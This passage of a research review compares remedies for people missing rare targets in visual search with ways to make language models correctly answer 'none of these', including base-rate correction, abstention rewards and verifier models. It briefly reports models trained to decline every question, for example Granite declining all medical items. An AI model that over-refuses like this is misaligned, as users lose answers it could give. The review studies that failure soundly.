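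Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, compared bursts with a method that might disrupt real work less. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. In the control block, 10% of 250 trials had a T, and the students received no feedback. The other block added 50 trials with feedback. Half of the students did these in a single burst, in which 50% of the trials on average had a T. For the others, the added trials were "probes", which always had a T and were scattered among the ordinary trials.

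Both methods helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and by similar amounts. False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout. The students took about a quarter of a second longer to answer "absent" in the blocks with extra trials, so they may have searched more thoroughly.

The extra trials made Ts more common. The probes raised the share of trials with a T from a tenth to a quarter, which triples the odds that any given trial has one. This shifts an ideal observer's criterion as much as tripling the penalty for a miss would. The burst raised the share from a tenth to a sixth, which multiplies the odds by 1.8.

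Becker and colleagues interpret the steady false-alarm rate as evidence that the extra trials improved sensitivity. But people hardly ever mistake an L for a T, so a lower criterion might barely raise the false-alarm rate. In a later experiment with 32 people, probes raised the share of targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%. If the false-alarm rate had started at 1%, a change in criterion alone would have raised it to only about 1.8%, or one more false alarm per person. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms were too rare for them to calculate d′ or c.

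Eye movements provide better evidence that probes can improve sensitivity. In the same experiment, people searched displays of 24 items for either a T or an O, and the same letter was the target in 80% of the probes. People failed to look at the target on 17.8% of the trials that had one without probes, and on 12.5% with probes. With probes, they tended to look first at items that resembled the more common probe target, but they didn't inspect significantly more items before answering "absent". The share of targets that they looked at but failed to report might have fallen if they had become readier to accept an item as a target, but it didn't change significantly.

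This also means that probes may not help with targets that look different. In another experiment, Becker and colleagues varied how many of the probes contained each target. When every probe contained the same target, people found that target more often in the ordinary trials, but not the other one. They found a target slightly more often even when it appeared in only 20% of the probes.

This is a problem for baggage screening, where threats vary widely in appearance. But the match may not have to be exact. In the 2007 burst experiment, the specific guns and knives that people searched for in the burst were different from those in the ordinary trials.

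Probes don't seem to need feedback to work. In their last experiment, Becker and colleagues gave feedback on the probes to about half of 81 people. The rest couldn't distinguish the probes from ordinary trials. On average, people found 74.4% of the targets in blocks with probes and 68.7% in blocks without them. The improvement didn't differ significantly between the groups. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making people expect more targets.

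They still recommend feedback, partly because the group that received it found more targets overall (75.1%, compared with 68.0% in the other group). But the gap was not significantly larger in the blocks with probes than in the control blocks, where neither group received feedback, so the feedback group may simply have been better at the task.

Airports already use a similar system, called Threat Image Projection. It inserts a picture of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and tells screeners who spot it that it was artificial. Many countries require the system, mainly to train and monitor staff. In the United States, screeners whose monthly performance falls below the required standard must take more training.

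Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which threat detection rose in airports that adopted the system, compared with those that didn't. This is the closest thing to a field test of inserted targets, but the airports may have differed in other ways. Screeners also reported that the system made their work more engaging, so they could have improved because they were more alert, or better trained, rather than because they expected more threats. The detection rate also doesn't measure how many more harmless bags they stopped. Outside researchers can't easily investigate these questions because performance data from the system are classified.

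### Feedback, rewards and motivation

Experimenters can also lower people's criterion by making them believe that they miss more targets than they do. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* argues that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. When few trials have a target, people can miss a large share of the targets before their misses equal their false alarms. If they think they have missed more, they should become more willing to report a target.

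In that experiment, Schwark and colleagues gave accurate feedback on most trials, but on 20% of the trials without a target, they told people that they had missed one. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people then made fewer real misses but a larger proportion of false alarms. People also gained points for right answers and lost them for wrong ones, so the experiment couldn't show whether false feedback works without points.

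Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota tested false feedback without rewards, along with two ways of motivating people. Their participants had no medical training. Each group had 20 people, and each person searched 500 pictures, 20 of which contained a target. The table compares each group that received a remedy with an otherwise similar group that didn't.

| Remedy | Search | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
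|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False feedback about misses | Mammograms | Fewer | More | No clear change | Lower |
| False feedback about misses and false alarms | Mammograms | No clear change | More | No clear change | Lower |
| Signing a pledge | Letters | Fewer | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Signing a pledge | Mammograms | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
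| Reading about the importance of the task | Mammograms | Fewer | No clear change | No clear change | Lower |

In the first experiment, one group learned after each block that they were missing about 40% of cancers, while most people missed 20%. This feedback made them more willing to report a cancer but did not clearly change how well they could recognise one. A third group, who learned that they were missing fewer cancers than average, performed much like people who received no feedback.

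In the second experiment, people were told that they were also making too many false alarms, to keep false alarms from rising. They still made more of them, and this time they didn't clearly miss fewer cancers. The evidence on misses was inconclusive, though, so the remedy may have had a small benefit that a test with 20 people per group couldn't detect.

The pledge committed people to search as well and answer as accurately as they could. Before signing it, they read that finding rare targets matters in cancer screening and airport security, so the benefit may not have come from signing. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota suggest that the pledge made no difference with mammograms because people already cared about finding cancer. But in the last experiment, people missed fewer cancers after reading an emotive passage about the harm that a wrong diagnosis can cause, so they could evidently still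 be motivated further.

It is hard to tell whether the pledge and the passage changed sensitivity (d′) or the criterion (c). If people find more targets while making the same number of false alarms, the usual formulas give both a higher d′ and a lower c. With such small groups, chance could easily determine which of these changes is statistically significant. The result for the passage is especially uncertain because the evidence for a lower criterion was weak.

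Rewards can lower the criterion without the deception that false feedback involves. If an employer pays more for finding a rare target than for correctly clearing a harmless bag, the best criterion for the screener is lower. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota cite a 2009 experiment in which Navalpakkam and colleagues reduced the low-prevalence effect by rewarding correct responses and penalising misses.

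*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* tested rewards in searches for several targets, some rarer than others. People found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same. But when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect, so a modest bonus may not offset extreme rarity.

### Changing the task

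One change to the task seemed to eliminate the low-prevalence effect. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* compared ordinary search with "similarity search", in which people pick the item that most resembles the target, whether or not the target is there. People missed rare targets much more often than common ones with ordinary instructions, but the experimenters detected no such effect with similarity search, which required no training.

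Similarity search makes the task a forced choice, so people's criterion for reporting a target can't cause a miss. But they also pick something from every display, including those without a target. As Becker and colleagues point out, an airport that used only this method would flag an item in every bag as suspicious.

Someone therefore still has to decide whether the chosen item is a weapon. *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect* tested whether the benefit remains after that decision. People clicked on the most T-like item among shapes that closely resembled Ts, and some then said whether it was a true T. Similarity search reduced the low prevalence effect in some circumstances, but people were less likely to accept a true T when true Ts were rare.

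The same thing happened with road videos. People clicked on the most hazardous place in each clip and then decided whether they would need to respond to it. They located both common and rare hazards, but the low-prevalence effect returned in their yes-or-no answers. Similarity search can therefore help people find the right item without making them more willing to report it.

Letting people correct their last response is easy to do, but it only helps with a different kind of miss, the kind that people realise they have made. It removed most misses of rare tools in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, with almost no false alarms, but did much less for rare road hazards.

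Letting people correct their responses seems more useful in airports than in radiology. Airport screeners spend about three to five seconds on a bag, while Fleck and Mitroff report that radiology readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Fleck and Mitroff suggest letting airport screeners reverse the conveyor belt. People in the mammogram experiments by Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota could also correct their responses, so any gains from false feedback or motivation were measured with correction already available.

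Slowing people down has a poor record, even though they tend to answer "absent" sooner when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff suggest several reasons it failed in the 2007 research. People may have waited before starting to search, so the delay gave them no more time to look. Keeping track of their speed may also have distracted them, or the delay may have been too short to overcome the habit of answering "absent". But extra time would do little to help people who have already seen the target and want more evidence before reporting it.

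Other attempts to make searches more thorough have also failed. Becker and colleagues describe experiments in which an eye tracker showed people which parts of the display they hadn't yet looked at. People didn't search more thoroughly, and the low-prevalence effect was no smaller. Showing each display in two halves, one after the other, didn't reduce the effect either.

People found more targets overall when they were filmed while searching, but the gap in miss rates between rare and common targets remained. Filming may still be useful. If it reduced misses from 10% to 5% for common targets and from 30% to 25% for rare ones, the gap would still be 20 percentage points, but an airport would miss one-sixth fewer rare weapons. Researchers who measure only the gap could overlook this benefit.

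Warnings alone don't seem to be enough to prevent misses. Fleck and Mitroff warned everyone in their experiment to resist answering "absent" automatically, but people who couldn't correct their responses still missed many of the rare tools. The warning may have prevented some misses, but the experiment had no unwarned group for comparison.

### Second readers, selection and training

Double reading can improve sensitivity (d′) as well as lower the criterion (c). Two people search the same picture independently, and a report from either counts as a detection. Suppose each finds 70% of cancers and raises false alarms on 3% of healthy scans. If their errors are unrelated, the pair will find 91% of cancers and raise false alarms on 5.9% of healthy scans. Treated as a single observer, the pair has a d′ of 2.9 and a c of 0.1, compared with 2.4 and 0.7 for each reader.

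The benefit disappears if both readers miss the same cancers. This could easily happen if both have learned that cancers are rare and both require equally strong evidence before reporting one. The pair would still do better than one reader if they sometimes disagreed about the more ambiguous scans, but by less than the calculation suggests.

Experiments have produced different results on how much a second reader helps. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips found in 2021 that double reading reduced misses of rare targets. Becker and colleagues and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* report that working in pairs didn't help in the 2007 research by Wolfe and colleagues, but Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota cite the same research as evidence that it did. Becker and colleagues also warn that double reading may be too expensive for many workplaces, even if it works.

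*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cancers into a radiologist's workload, as with probes, did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which a second person reads every mammogram. These "catch trials" may not take much less work either, depending on how common cancers have to seem. In a set of 1,000 mammograms with five cancers, a clinic would have to add about 106 known cases to raise the share with cancer to 10%. Raising it to 50% would take 990, nearly as much extra reading as double screening.

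Software can act as a second reader by marking suspicious areas, but people may rely on it too much. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) tested such marks in simulated mammogram searches. People missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the right place. When it was wrong, they missed more cancers and made more false alarms than they did without marks. The net benefit therefore depends on how often the software is right and how readily people trust it.

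Employers could also choose staff who are good at finding rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* proposes that some people are predictably better at it. According to research that Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota cite, older adults show a smaller low-prevalence effect because they search for longer before giving up. But selecting people only for low miss rates might favour those who report almost everything. A selection test would have to measure false alarms too, and employers would need evidence that its scores predict performance in the real job, where targets are much rarer than in most experiments.

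Training may improve sensitivity more directly. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 categories of harmless item that passengers may carry, instead of learning what weapons look like. Across four experiments with simulated baggage, they learned to use this knowledge to search effectively. This approach could complement probes, which seem to help only with threats that resemble the inserted ones, because screeners wouldn't need to know in advance what a threat looks like. However, the experiments tested novices, and experienced screeners may already know most of the harmless items well.

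## Do the screening remedies work for models?

Researchers can change a person's criterion only indirectly, for example with rewards, false feedback or short bursts of trials in which targets are common. Anyone who can read the probability a model gives to "none of these" can change its threshold directly, by adding a number to the log-odds of that answer. But no threshold helps much if the model can't tell questions where nothing fits from questions where something does.

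### Correcting the expected base rate

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a formula for correcting a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, when a category is more or less common in use than in training. This correction is the machine counterpart of making targets seem more common.

Let π be the share of none-fits cases in training and π′ the share in use. A well-trained model's odds that nothing fits are the likelihood ratio of the evidence multiplied by the training odds, π/(1 − π). If the two kinds of case look the same in use as they did in training, the likelihood ratio is still right and only the base rate is out of date. We can therefore divide by the old odds and multiply by the new ones. In logarithms, this becomes

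corrected log-odds = model's log-odds + ln[π′/(1 − π′)] − ln[π/(1 − π)]

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of correction logit adjustment, "logit" being another word for log-odds.

Suppose 1% of a model's training cases had no correct option, but 20% of the cases it is used on have none. The log-odds of these rates are −4.60 and −1.39, so the correction adds 3.21 to the log-odds of "none", which multiplies the odds by about 25. If the model gives "none" a probability of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, and the corrected odds are 2.75 to 1, or a probability of 73%. If both errors are equally bad, the model should say "none" whenever its original probability is above about 4%.

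How much the correction helps depends on sensitivity. The table shows an ideal observer before and after the correction, when nothing fits in 20% of cases and both kinds of error count equally.

| d′ | None-fits cases caught | False "none" rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% → 0.6% | 0% → 0.1% | 80.0% → 80.0% |
| 1.5 | 1% → 43% | 0.01% → 4.7% | 80.2% → 84.9% |
| 3 | 49% → 85% | 0.1% → 2.5% | 89.7% → 95.0% |

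With a d′ of 0.5, the observer still does best by almost never saying "none", even though it now has the right base rate.

Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on equal numbers of two categories and tested it on sets with different shares of each. When the first category made up 10% of the cases, correcting for the true share raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. They also tested a way to estimate the share when it is unknown. The method starts from the training share, corrects the probability for every new case, averages these probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. This took at most five rounds. When the true share was 10%, the estimate averaged 14.7%, and accuracy still reached 93.6%.

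The correction assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when it gives a 10% chance that nothing fits, nothing fits 10% of the time. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, note that modern neural networks aren't calibrated, but find that the method works very well after suitable recalibration. Skipping recalibration can reverse a decision. If a model's log-odds are twice as far from zero as they should be, a stated 1% really means about 9%. In the example above, the formula turns 1% into 20%, so the model picks an option, but it turns 9% into 71%, so the model should say "none".

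The formula also assumes that none-fits cases are the same kind in training and in use. For example, the model that Abdumalikov and colleagues trained on random passages almost never declined when a passage was on the question's own subject. A constant large enough to make it decline in such cases might also make it decline many questions it could answer. If no training case lacked a correct option, π is zero and the formula gives no finite correction.

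*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which is about evaluating medical predictions, derives the same adjustment. *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (2018) extends it to classifiers that can decline to answer, by first correcting the probabilities and then applying the rule for declining.

All of these methods were designed for classifiers with fixed categories. A language model can say "nothing fits" in many ways, so the correction is easiest to apply when the question lists a "none" option and the operator can read its probability. Even then, a model that reasons at length may settle on an answer before it picks an option, in which case the option probabilities will be near 0% or 100% and reveal little about how close the decision was.

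### Changing the payoff

Employers can reward people for finding rare targets. Developers can similarly use reinforcement fine-tuning to reward models for saying "I don't know" instead of answering wrongly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. More generally, if declining earns r points, the threshold is (1 + r)/2.

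Wei and colleagues varied r while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer factual questions from the CRAG dataset using retrieved documents. The first row shows a reward that treats declining like a wrong answer.

| Points for declining | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
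| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the value from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and reduced correct ones by less than four percentage points. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 eliminated more correct answers than wrong ones. This is expected given the thresholds, since the additional questions declined should be ones the model had a 50–75% chance of getting right.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried similar rewards on two smaller models, using medical exam questions with "I don't know" as a fifth option. When declining earned −0.5 points, neither model ever declined, which makes sense because random guessing among four answers already meets the 25% threshold. When declining earned 0.3 points, Qwen3-4B declined 41% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 27% to 10%, but its correct ones fell from 65% to 48%. Granite-3.3-2B declined everything.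 The test had only about 100 questions, but we would expect this result from a model with poor sensitivity. Granite could answer about 47% of the questions, which is below the 65% threshold, so if it couldn't tell which ones it knew, declining them all would earn the most points.

Training can also push a model into declining every question. The usual algorithm samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that many groups early in training contain only wrong answers and refusals, so declining is always the better response in them. Once a model declines every time, all its responses score the same and it stops learning. To avoid this, *KARL* rewards declining only when no sampled answer is correct, and begins with a stage that mixes in ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

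They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions and tested it on that dataset and three others. Each cell gives the percentages of questions the model answered correctly and incorrectly, and it declined to answer the rest.

| Question set | Right-or-wrong reward | Fixed three-level reward | Gao and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 56.3 / 43.7 | 34.9 / 11.5 | 42.7 / 16.7 |
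| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 76.8 / 23.2 | 61.4 / 6.3 | 67.9 / 8.6 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 66.0 / 34.0 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | 82.4 / 17.6 | 71.9 / 10.0 | 80.0 / 10.9 |

Both three-level rewards reduced wrong answers on unfamiliar sets, but the fixed one also led to many fewer correct answers. On ARC-Challenge, it scored slightly lower than the right-or-wrong reward even with a point deducted for each wrong answer. The newer reward led to more wrong answers than the fixed one but also more correct answers on every set, and it scored higher with the same deduction.

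Wei and colleagues also found that the gains carried over to mathematics. After training only on CRAG, Llama answered 12.7% of the problems in GSM8K incorrectly, down from 16.3%, and declined 2.7%. A model trained instead to imitate "I don't know" on questions it never got right declined 91% of the same problems. According to Wen and colleagues, some researchers think such imitation training teaches a general ability to decline, while others have found that it doesn't transfer well between subjects.

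Other rewards depend on how hard each question is for the model. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes one for models that search the web. This reward also changes during training if the model starts declining too often or too rarely. Pan and colleagues give more credit for declining when most of the model's attempts at a question fail. Their method scored higher than the fixed reward for well-judged refusals on 17 of 31 question sets, barely more than half, and they trained each model only once.

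*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further by giving an expression of uncertainty the same reward as a correct answer. Never answering would then be the safest policy, but a second penalty discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. The model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on one set and from 49.4% to 60.9% on GPQA.

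These experiments mostly reward "I don't know" on questions that have answers. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) uses unanswerable problems, including some made by Shi and colleagues, at a mixing ratio of about 30%. Declining an unanswerable problem earns 0.3 points, or one point if the model also identifies what is missing. On an answerable problem, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer earns nothing, and "I don't know" loses a point.

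This reward discourages false "nones" more than false answers. Suppose a model solves half of the answerable problems like the current one and can always say what is missing from an unanswerable one. It should decline only if it is more than 60% sure that the problem is unanswerable, compared with 33% under Shi and colleagues' scoring. If it can never say what is missing, the threshold rises to 83%. Liang and colleagues nevertheless report that their small model declined far more unanswerable questions than before, rivalled much larger models, and still did well on answerable questions. The high mixing ratio and an earlier stage of imitation training may have offset the strict reward. Part of their test used the same kinds of question as the imitation training, so the results only partly show how the model handles unfamiliar cases.

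When Jha and colleagues trained Granite on open-ended mathematics, it never learned to decline to answer, because it had done so too rarely beforehand for there to be many refusals to reward. It began to decline when they first trained it to imitate examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". Wrong answers then fell from 54% to 26%, and correct answers fell from 46% to 35%.

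### Choosing first and judging second

Similarity search helps people find the item most like a target, but they still have to decide whether it is one. A model can do these two steps in separate requests. In the first, the operator asks for the closest option and doesn't allow "none". In the second, the operator shows the model only the question and the chosen option, and asks whether that option is correct. The operator can then set a threshold for accepting it.

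The yes-or-no test by Wang, Zhao and colleagues roughly indicates what the second step could achieve. If Llama 3 70B judged its closest option the way it judged options in that test, it would give false answers to about 58% of questions where nothing fits, down from 77% when "none" is printed as an option. It would also wrongly say "none" to 3% of answerable questions. A neutral threshold would bring both error rates to about 20%. The real results would probably be worse, because the closest wrong option is harder to reject than an average one.

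*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested a related procedure on questions with several correct options. The model picks the best option, and the program removes it from the list. The program then adds "none of the above" to the list, and the model keeps choosing until it picks that or a rule based on the model's confidence ends the process. Once the model has picked every correct option, none of the remaining ones fits, as in a question without a correct answer.

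Across seven small models, this procedure found exactly the right set of options about 30% more often than asking about each option separately, with about a third as many requests. "None of the above" also worked better than "I don't know" as the signal to stop. But the models chose the right number of options in only 21–38% of questions. Every question had at least two correct options, so the experiment can't show whether a model would reject its first choice.

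Models that judge each option separately can still accept too many options or too few. When asked a yes-or-no question about each option, one model found 90% of the correct options, but only 40% of the options it accepted were correct. Another found 61% of the correct options, and 80% of those it accepted were correct. When Xu and colleagues instead told three larger models to examine each option in turn within a single reply, the models chose too few options more often than they did without that instruction. An operator would therefore have to set the threshold for accepting an option separately for each model, using cases with and without a correct option.

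### A second reader

A second model can check the first model's answers, as a second radiologist checks the first one's readings. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, had small models attempt each mathematics or science problem four times. If the answers differed, a stronger model examined the reasoning behind each and marked it sound or flawed. The program then chose the sound answer with the most votes.

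Having a stronger model check the small models' work with a prescribed checklist raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.9 percentage points on three sets of problems, compared with taking the most common answer. It corrected 148 wrong answers and changed four right answers to wrong ones. When the small models checked their own work with the same instructions, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 3.3 points. They judged their own reasoning sound roughly ten times as often as the stronger model did. The stronger model did even better when it could judge the answers in its own way, so its ability mattered more than the procedure.

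The procedure never answers that nothing fits. If the checker rejects every answer, the program keeps the most common one. It could return "none" instead, but Agrawal and colleagues don't report how often that would be right. The checker also runs only on problems where the attempts disagree, and a near-miss might lead to the same wrong choice in all four attempts. Catching such cases would require checking unanimous answers too, which would take more computation.

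Even a good checker can produce many false "nones" when questions without a correct answer are rare. For example, 2% of 10,000 questions might have no correct answer, and the model being checked might always answer and be right whenever a correct answer exists. If the checker catches 80% of the false answers and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones, it catches 160 false answers and rejects 490 correct ones.

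A checker can also use the first model's internal states. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, trained simple classifiers to recognise unanswerable mathematics problems from these states as a model reasons. By the end of the reasoning, most of the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. When a classifier signals that a problem may be unanswerable, the method encourages the model to decline.

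| Model | Unanswerable problems declined | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

The models usually gave the right reason for declining, so they weren't just refusing more often at random. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. That drop may understate the number of false "nones", since accuracy doesn't fall when a model wrongly declines a problem it would have got wrong anyway. The method also worked on simpler word problems, but both sets of problems were mathematical.

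A separate classifier can therefore compensate for poor sensitivity in a model's answers by using information that the answers leave out. Liu and colleagues did something comparable in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* by strengthening the models' internal check of a tool's purpose relative to the matching of its inputs. Neither method will help if the model has no internal sign that an answer is missing. The model then needs better training examples, such as near-misses, or a more capable checker.

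### Seeding known cases into live use

Airports use Threat Image Projection to monitor screeners, and a company could measure a model's false-answer rate in a similar way:

1. Choose past requests for which the right tool or option is known.
2. Copy each request and remove that tool or option, checking that nothing left in the list would do.
3. Send the copies to the model along with ordinary requests, but block any action it tries to take and keep the replies from users.
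4. Count how often it gives a false answer to the copies, and how often it wrongly says "none" to the unaltered requests.

About 680 copies are enough to estimate a false-answer rate of around 20% to within three percentage points. If 2% of ordinary requests have no correct answer, the company would have to check about 34,000 of them to find 680 such cases.

Copies sent in separate requests wouldn't change the criterion of a model with fixed settings, whereas probes do change the criterion of human screeners. Seeding alone therefore wouldn't add false "nones". To change how readily the model answers "none", the company would have to use the results to adjust the threshold or retrain the model.

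The results could also reveal the natural base rate. If the model says "none" to a share H of the copies, a share F of answerable requests, and a share s of all live requests, then the base rate is

p = (s − F)/(H − F)

If a model says that nothing fits on 60% of questions without a correct option (H), 3% of questions with one (F) and 10% of live requests (s), then about 12% of live requests have no correct option. Saerens and colleagues describe this calculation as the standard way to estimate a changed base rate, although the repeated-averaging method was more accurate in their test. The estimate could then be used to correct the threshold.

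Measuring both error rates would also show whether changing the threshold is worth trying. A model with an H of 60% and an F of 3% has a d′ of 2.1. A model with an H of 20% and an F of 10% has a d′ of only 0.4, and it would have to say "none" to about 43% of answerable requests to catch 60% of none-fits cases.

These figures apply only to the kind of case the company seeds. Removing the right tool from a list doesn't produce a question with a false premise. If the remaining tools are unrelated to the request, the copies will also be easier than natural near-misses. The company would need to keep adding copies based on mistakes that users report and measure error rates separately for each kind of case.
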